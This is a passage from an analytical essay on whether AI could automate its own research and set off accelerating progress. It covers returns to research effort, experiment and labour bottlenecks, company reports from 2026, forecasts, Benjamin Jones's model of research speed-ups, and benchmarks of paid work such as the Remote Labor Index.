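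We can't tell from the historical estimates of r how much these limits matter. The estimates reflect some duplication, because human researchers duplicate work too, but they come from workforces that grew over years, and nobody has observed a research workforce grow a thousandfold in a few months. As Trammell points out, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

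### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Another limit comes from the research tasks that AI can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines AI's capability as the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency as the work it does per chip. In the paper's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

Greater efficiency alone again runs into a ceiling, this time because human researchers are limited. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, σ is 0.61, and the human researchers all move to the other half. Even unlimited AI would then raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 350 times today's output. Greater capability alone doesn't help for long either, because the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total effort can't exceed what people and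 AI can supply together.

The paper measures capability with time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper estimates from METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. It attributes just under half of the growth in horizons to better software.

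It estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the 1 that acceleration requires. The return for capability is 3.45.

These numbers are very uncertain, so the paper repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases. In another 37 percent, only efficiency falls short, and in 7 percent, only capability does. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

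The 49 percent isn't a forecast. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could make acceleration less likely, and the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to research, which could make it more likely.

The estimate for capability is also somewhat doubtful. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days and each doubling automated 60 percent of the remaining work, AI would take over more than 90 percent of what remained each year. This assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. But a good researcher might need just ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, and AI could still be bad at this after learning to do month-long programming projects.

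The breadth of the AI matters for capability. A narrow system that did one part of AI research could become ever cheaper to run, but the parts it couldn't do would soon limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe the likely result as a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50 percent of their maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

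To sustain the loop, AI has to do nearly all of AI research, including choosing problems, writing code and interpreting results. It doesn't have to run a warehouse or treat a patient, and a team of specialised systems could divide the research between them. However, an AI that could plan, write, analyse data and judge evidence well enough to do all of AI research might also be useful in many other office jobs, in which case it wouldn't stay narrow for long.

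### Signs of a speed-up

Most of the direct evidence comes from asking researchers how much AI helps them. METR (2026) lists two such estimates, about fourfold from Anthropic's staff and about twofold from a wider survey, and recommends great caution about both. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code as before, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop would need each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, so a fourfold gain in productivity over that period is about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. The researchers think even fourfold is probably too high,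 but they expect each point to become more valuable as models improve.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it to show that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. He argues that this rules out the strictest views about how much experiments limit progress, and the table of ceilings supports him. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double the pace. With σ at 0.7, the ceiling is a fivefold speed-up, and about 5.4 times as much thinking would double the pace. Anthropic's supply of chips also wasn't fixed during this period, which makes the comparison more favourable to AI than a software-only loop would be.

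The speed-up might instead come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models drove this acceleration, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning later.

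That explanation fits the public scores well, and it doesn't require AI to have done any of the research. Davidson answers that faster progress is still evidence for a stronger loop, whatever caused it. If AI didn't supply extra effort, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected. But a new training method can also produce a single jump, after which research is no more productive than before.

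The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures of ability and found it in three. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, which differs from how companies have recently trained their models.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' own reports from late 2026 seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

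This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much, but weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, which Google hadn't reached. A steady rate of progress could also hide a contribution from AI, if research was getting harder and would otherwise have slowed.

About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI helping people to design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, so the remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. He gave no measurement to support it, and the head of an AI company has reasons to describe its methods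 favourably.

OpenAI's figures show the sharpest change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

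According to the figures, OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster, at least for predicting its own code, but the cause is unclear from them. One simple explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Such a backlog would produce rapid improvement until it ran out. The record of rapid improvement covers less than a year, which is too short to tell whether it came from a backlog or from a feedback loop in AI research.

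A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from writing out more text before they answer. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

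Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in his article that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing went into training Claude. If so, they have probably underestimated how fast software improves, and correcting that would raise estimates of r. But Kaplan doesn't separate improvements that AI found from those that people found. He also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that experiments will be the bottleneck.

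### What forecasters expect

Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a small study from August 2025 on whether growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a 20 percent chance, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave it an 8 percent chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

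All the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, the most any of them had given was a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

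The forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of a speed-up and are only as reliable as that estimate. In a revised version of his article, which discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once it arrived. AI that replaced every researcher in 2027 would remove the limit set by human labour, but the company that owned it would still have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments.

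## Whether research can be automated before most other work

The research-first camp expects AI to take over AI research while most people keep their jobs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that AI will be able to do a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do a researcher's whole job, because that job takes such a wide range of skills. They also argue that research and development (R&D) contributes too little to the economy to be AI's most valuable use.

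Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. For example, research might be very valuable to automate and still be one of the last kinds of work that AI can fully do.

### How much growth comes from research

From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of that to research paid for by private companies. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, based on estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, private and public research account for about a fifth of the growth. Capital deepening accounts for about half, and much of the rest came from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

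One percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is about five times the effect of 1 percent more research. Employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so ordinary work is a much bigger market for AI. Research is also less profitable than its benefits suggest, because competitors and customers get many of those benefits without paying for them.

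Critics reply that these spillovers make research look less important than it is. If one factory copies a technique from another, the statistics may not link the improvement to the laboratory that invented the technique. Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity (TFP), 1 percent more research would raise output by only about 0.3 percent, half the effect of 1 percent more labour.

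Erdil and Barnett's accounting also leaves out research's indirect effect on investment. Research raises incomes, and people invest part of the gain in machines and buildings, which the statistics count as capital deepening. If capital receives 40 percent of income, this reinvestment turns each point of TFP growth into 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, points of growth in output per hour. Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 to 0.67 points, or 35 percent of the total. If research also caused all 0.8 points of TFP growth in the period, it contributed 1.33 points, or 70 percent. Their figure of a fifth is therefore near the bottom of a wide range.

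### Where an extra AI worker would add most

Critics also object that researchers are scarce and expensive today, so current spending on them is weak evidence of how useful millions of cheap ones would be.

We can test this with Erdil and Barnett's own numbers. Suppose an economy has 100 people in ordinary jobs and 5 in research. Five AI workers would increase ordinary labour by 5 percent or double the research workforce. The table shows how many times larger output would eventually become if all the AI workers did one kind of work. It uses 0.6 for the response to labour and two alternative values for the response to research, 0.12 (a fifth of 0.6) and 0.3.

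| AI workers added | All in ordinary jobs | All in research (0.12) | All in research (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 times | 1.09 times | 1.23 times |
| 100 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 4.2 times | 1.9 times | 4.9 times |

Even at the lower figure of 0.12, the first few AI workers would add about three times as much in research as in ordinary work. By the time there are 100, another would add more in ordinary work. At 0.3, research keeps its advantage until there are about 1,800 AI workers. So the critics are right that present spending is a poor guide, but cheap and plentiful AI doesn't always favour research.

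The table's assumptions favor research: laboratories and equipment expand along with the researchers, a workforce 200 times as large can stay productive, and no single task holds back the rest. The table also includes the benefits of research to everyone, while a company cares about its own. In the first row, a company that kept less than about a third of the benefit of its research would earn more by supplying ordinary workers. AI companies probably keep more of the benefit, because they use their own improvements.

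### What a medical scientist does all day

Erdil and Barnett's second argument starts from 14 tasks that O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. Of the five most important tasks, only setting standards for drug doses and manufacturing is among those six. The most important task is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

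The other five reasoning tasks are teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, discussing health standards with officials and advising other professionals. AI could skip most of these and still make discoveries. The eight tasks it couldn't skip include preparing tissue samples and studying how diseases spread, so the medical example supports Erdil and Barnett's argument more strongly than the count of 6 out of 14 does.

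However, those eight tasks aren't equally hard for AI. Three clearly require manual work: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and using equipment such as electron microscopes. The other five, such as planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, mix desk work with work in laboratories or clinics. Erdil and Barnett also asked GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or physical presence. AI agents have become much better at using computers since then, but physical work remains a serious obstacle.

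*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) ranks jobs using Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse. It scores 19,000 O\*NET tasks on properties such as how much data exists about them and how much they depend on know-how that people can't put into words. Management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. This supports the idea that AI will do much of a scientist's work before a builder's. But managers are as exposed as scientists, so the index doesn't suggest that research will be automated before other office work.

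### Sixty tasks in AI research

AI research involves no tissue samples, so the medical example doesn't apply well to it. O\*NET is also too vague to help. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore drew up a more detailed list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. The category "Run", for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished models available to customers. They rated how far current AI automates each task, using this scale:

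| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | Almost everything |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

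The ratings show which parts of the job still depend on people, but they don't measure how close AI research is to full automation. Denain and colleagues call them quite subjective. They add that AI might make some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, unnecessary, and that nobody knows which tasks AI has to master before progress takes off. An average could be very misleading. If 55 of 60 tasks had a rating of 5 and the other five had a rating of 2, the average would be 4.75, yet people would still drive five essential tasks.

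Coding at Google would probably rate 3 or 4, since the company reported in October that people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Their prediction about coding has held up well so far, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

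Erdil and Barnett would reply that AI still needs to manage long projects, work with other people and operate ordinary software. An agent with those skills could also do a great deal of accounting, administration and customer support. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They asked workers to evaluate how well AI performed more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations. AI seems to be improving at many kinds of office work at the same time, and they found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks.

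Whether AI is employed to do a job depends on more than whether it can do it, and AI companies have several reasons to automate their own research early. If an agent costs $100 an hour to run, it's worth using in place of a researcher who costs $400 an hour but not a clerk who costs $30. The companies know the work well and have years of records to train on. Few regulations require a person to do it. Mistakes also do less harm than in many jobs, because a bad research idea may waste an experiment, while a pharmacist's mistake can kill someone.

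So AI research could be the first large field to run without people, even if AI becomes able to do most office work at about the same time. Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research would speed up AI progress much, partly because experiments need chips. Their objection doesn't address which job would be automated first.

### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper on weak links with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, has a model of how much AI could speed up any field of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the answer depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how severely the other tasks hold it back. The rate of progress is proportional to

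(average of rⱼ^θ)^(1/θ)

where rⱼ is the amount of research task j that gets done, and θ measures how severe the bottlenecks are. This is the earlier formula for output, applied to research, with θ = (σ − 1)/σ. When θ is −1, σ is 0.5.

A laboratory in the model divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. Benjamin Jones assumes that one third goes to machines at first, because in official statistics about two thirds of research spending goes to people's pay and the rest to equipment, buildings and materials.

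If θ is −1 and all the existing machines became infinitely productive, progress would be (2/3)⁻², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, and was infinitely productive at them, progress would be 4 times as fast. If it took over 90 percent of them, progress would be 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative in a field if it makes progress ten times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely productive at the tasks it does, it would have to take over about half of human research tasks to reach that threshold.

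These are upper limits, because the machines include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which wouldn't all become infinitely productive. The middle column of the next table uses the same equations but leaves existing equipment as it is. In that column, AI does its new tasks for free and people do the rest.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Speed of progress, equipment unchanged | Speed of progress, all machines infinitely productive |
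|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 2.25 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 6.25 times | 225 times |
| 100% | 9 times | No limit |

In the model, replacing every researcher while leaving equipment unchanged would make progress only nine times as fast, just short of the tenfold mark, because a third of spending goes on things other than people. In a field where that share is 5 percent, full automation could make progress up to 400 times as fast. Benjamin Jones therefore expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but perhaps to have only a modest effect on drug development and particle physics.

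The value of θ is uncertain. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated it for hundreds of fields from how results vary with the people who work on them, and found a typical value of about −1. This is indirect evidence about AI, because one colleague may make up for another more or less easily than AI makes up for a missing experiment. If θ were −0.5, AI would need to take over only about 30 percent of human tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible.

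Bottlenecks between fields also matter. Mathematics could advance ten times as fast without making people much richer if progress in medicine, energy and construction stayed slow. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". He adds that much smaller effects would still be important. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

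### Desks and laboratories

Events in 2026 fit the model's contrast between fields fairly well. In September, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Teams of agents have also converted enormous proofs into a form that computers can check. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in theoretical physics that had looked out of reach because it required so much computing. Anthropic's Claude did it within about a month.

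Drug research has gone differently. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets and succeeded with 14. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. But like AlphaFold's predictions, these designs are only an early step in making a drug. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI eliminates three months of design work, development time falls by only 2.5 percent.

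*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly contrasts two research systems. Sakana AI's AI Scientist works mainly on machine learning and goes from an idea to a draft paper using only software. Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses, and human experts then choose which ones to test in the laboratory.

Scientists describe the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is like having about a fifth more researchers. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or collecting data, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific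 research but not lab experiments*.

A backlog can grow without science slowing down, because scientists may be testing as many hypotheses as before, or more, while thinking of new ones even faster. But some of the extra ideas in a longer backlog have yet to produce any knowledge. Scientists in general may also save less time than the people Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Many of those who save time also spend some of it checking AI's work. Hall reports that 46 percent of them use more than a quarter of the saved time this way.

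The partial automation of research so far has come from specialised and general models together. Scientists in the survey use specialised models about as much as coding assistants, and Codreanu and colleagues found that the specialised and general models mostly do different work. Language models help with coding, writing and general analysis, while specialised models make predictions and run simulations within a field.

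### Which research tasks scientists give to AI

Records of what scientists do with AI are more detailed than surveys. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which Benjamin Jones helped lead, covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code. The table compares those sessions with how researchers divide their research time. The figures come from Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) ("Anthropic's report analysing 200,000 scientific research sessions").

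| Kind of task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Researchers said in an accompanying survey that generating ideas and gathering data were the most important tasks, yet they used Claude relatively little for either. They used it most where it already performs well, and hardly at all for most physical tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests.

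The Anthropic report also estimates how much faster research could go, in scenarios it doesn't present as forecasts. Xinzhiyuan's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) ("Work just three days a week! Anthropic's 35-page report") says that AI used to its full current ability could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours researchers spend on a new study (median 38 percent). Output would roughly double in statistics and computer science. According to Park, it could rise 15- or 16-fold in those fields if AI did every non-physical step. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

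Those hours can also be used in the "equipment unchanged" version of Benjamin Jones's model. If AI took over 27 to 52 percent of human research tasks, progress would be 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast, which is close to the doubling in the report. Both calculations depend on assumptions about bottlenecks, so their agreement is only mild support. The report also relies on AI to classify the sessions. In tests with invented conversations, the classifier identified the task correctly 69 percent of the time, though it was more accurate about the session's field.

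A randomised trial suggests that bottlenecks can appear even when all the work happens at a desk. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes giving 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14 percent more projects based on data than a control group, but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

Social science projects can easily take years, so more papers may still appear after the six months the trial covered. The two groups also didn't differ much in how they worked. Among those with free access, 42 percent used AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of using slightly more AI, and it can't show what would happen if AI did the whole project. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that faster coding means faster research.

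### The order so far

Researchers have taken up AI faster than most workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55 percent of workers don't use AI regularly. A third said it saves them at least an hour a week, and 9 percent said eight hours or more. The scientists' average of nearly seven hours is high by comparison, although the two surveys chose people differently.

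This counts against the idea that AI would be slow to affect research, but Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about full automation. They expect AI to replace a large share of the workforce before it takes over research. The record on full automation is more favourable to them, since driverless taxis already do a whole ordinary job in several cities, while no leading AI company has reported that its research runs without people. But taxi driving is a single occupation, far short of a large share of the workforce.

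"Research" and "other work" are probably too broad for either side to be entirely right. There is a good chance that mathematics and AI research will be largely automated before most office work, because computers can test many of the results and the people who build AI know these fields well. Biology and medicine will probably be automated later than much office work, because they also need capable robots, and testing a drug in patients takes time even if AI designs it.

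If automation happened in that order, the research-first claim would be most likely to hold in software. The wider growth explosion described earlier depends more on chip research, which needs factories as well as computers.

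## What evidence would decide between the claims

A surge in economic growth would show that AI can transform the economy, but it might not show which of the three claims was right. If one general model took over research, office work and driving within a couple of years, supporters of all three could say they had expected it. We could distinguish between the claims only if some kinds of automation arrived well before others.

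| What happens | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Thousands of different specialised systems do nearly all paid work, and growth surges | The unity claim is false |
| AI does research and little else, and economic growth keeps accelerating | The breadth claim is false, and so is the unity claim in its usual form |
| AI does all AI research, but economic growth stays normal until AI also does most other work | The research-first claim is false for the economy as a whole |
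| One general system takes over research and most other work at about the same time | Very little, because all three claims fit |

Smaller tests on paid projects, business processes and AI research teams can show which of these outcomes is becoming more likely.

### Tests built from paid work

To compare one general model with many specialists, researchers need to test them on realistic work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 freelance projects from the website Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

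When the index launched in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. With roughly 230 scored projects, chance could move a score like Fable 5.2's by about 6 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the half-point gap between the other two models, but not Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points.

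The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose results take months to judge. Its projects also stay fixed while the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. A model could learn to do the 2025 projects just as clients stop paying people for them.

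Other tests give very different scores, partly because they differ in how much they leave for the AI to work out. OpenAI's GDPval uses single tasks from 44 occupations and supplies the necessary files. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after GDPval's release, yet AI's economic effects stayed muted. Real jobs also involve finding the right files, asking what the client meant and revising the work after criticism.

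Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours. The best model scores 75.5 percent. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents prepare tax work from clients' records and must spot problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it meets 95 percent of the marking criteria, and the best model passes 10.8 percent of the time.

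Agents' Last Exam sorts professional tasks into three levels of difficulty. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that most systems passed none of the tasks at the hardest level, though the newest models may do better.

| Test | Kind of work | Best score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single tasks from 44 occupations | Level with experts (GPT-5.2) | The AI gets clear instructions and all the files |
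| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Three professions |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | No contact with clients |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks at three levels | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) | Score predates the newest models |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | One profession |

Strict marking explains some of the low scores. Suppose a client has 20 requirements, and an AI meets each one 90 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it meets all 20 only 12 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it meets them all 54 percent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore produce a jump like the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

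### One general model against many specialists

If the unity claim is true, specialised systems should keep failing at work that one general model can do, however many of them there are. If it's false, the gap should close as specialists come to cover more fields. A fair test would have three kinds of system attempt the same few hundred paid projects:

- one general model working alone
- a team of copies of that model, each with different instructions
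- a set of specialised systems from different developers, with a router that sends each part of a project to one of them

The team of copies is included to separate the effects of specialisation from those of teamwork. If the copies and the specialists both did worse than the model working alone, the likely cause would be information lost at handovers. If only the specialists did worse, they probably lacked some ability that the general model had.

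Researchers should choose the router carefully, because a leading general model in that role could do the hard parts itself without anyone noticing. They should also choose the projects after the developers have finished their specialists, and include many rare jobs and jobs that span several fields, because supporters of the unity claim expect the specialists to leave gaps there.

People, rather than an AI, should judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that had matched human evaluators on earlier models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model. A judge could discover that the 3D model was crude only by opening the file.

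Each kind of system should also have the same budget. In the mid-2026 RLI tests, the limit per project was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $600 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $950 with Fable 5, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The true costs were lower, since many attempts stopped short of the limit. But Fable 5 could have completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and still cost more per accepted project.

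Prices also change so fast that researchers would have to test every system at about the same time. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, so the price of one attempt by Astra would buy six by Sol. For the specialised systems, the budget should include a share of the cost of building them.

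The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose two systems attempted the same 230 projects and got different results on 46 of them. One system would need to do better on about 31 of those 46, a lead of 7 percentage points across all 230, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Existing leaderboards provide little evidence about whether AI has to be unified, because they mostly compare general models with one another. A partial exception is Composer 2.5, which the software company Cursor tuned for programming. It passed 20.4 percent of Agents' Last Exam, not far behind GPT-5.5's 24.0 percent. But the comparison didn't control for cost, and a model tuned for programming may still have broad abilities.

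Even a clear win for the general model would show only that a general model is the better way to do this work. It wouldn't prove the unity claim, which is that the economy can't be transformed without one. A draw would be more informative because it would count heavily against the unity claim, at least for the kinds of work tested.

### Whether the gains come late

If the breadth claim is true, most of the gain from automating a process should come when AI takes over the last few steps that people still do. A company could check this by recording how many minutes of human work go into each finished result.

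Suppose an insurance claim takes a person 100 minutes. If AI does half the work and a person spends 10 minutes checking it, the claim takes 60 minutes of a person's time, so each worker handles 1.7 times as many claims. If AI does all but 5 minutes of the work and still needs the 10-minute check, each worker handles 6.7 times as many. Without the check, each worker handles 20 times as many. The AI has to be reliable enough to go unchecked for this last tripling of output, but it doesn't need any new skills.

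Some well-known forecasts assume a steadier pattern. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers use a formula that multiplies four numbers to estimate the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
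| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of output | 53.5% | 57% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The forecasts differ tenfold, and the first two rows account for a factor of about 6.5, so better surveys of what AI can do and where using it is profitable could settle much of the disagreement. They couldn't settle the breadth claim, because the formula assumes that doubling the number of automated tasks doubles the gain.

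A company could test which pattern is right by introducing AI at its branches in random order and comparing branches that have automated 50, 80 and 95 percent of a process. It would have to count finished results, such as signed contracts, because a branch could draft ten times as many contracts without signing any more of them.

The same data could help test the unity claim. Some processes that run almost entirely without people will use one general model, and others will use a chain of different systems. If both kinds show the same late jump in output, the jump doesn't require a single system.

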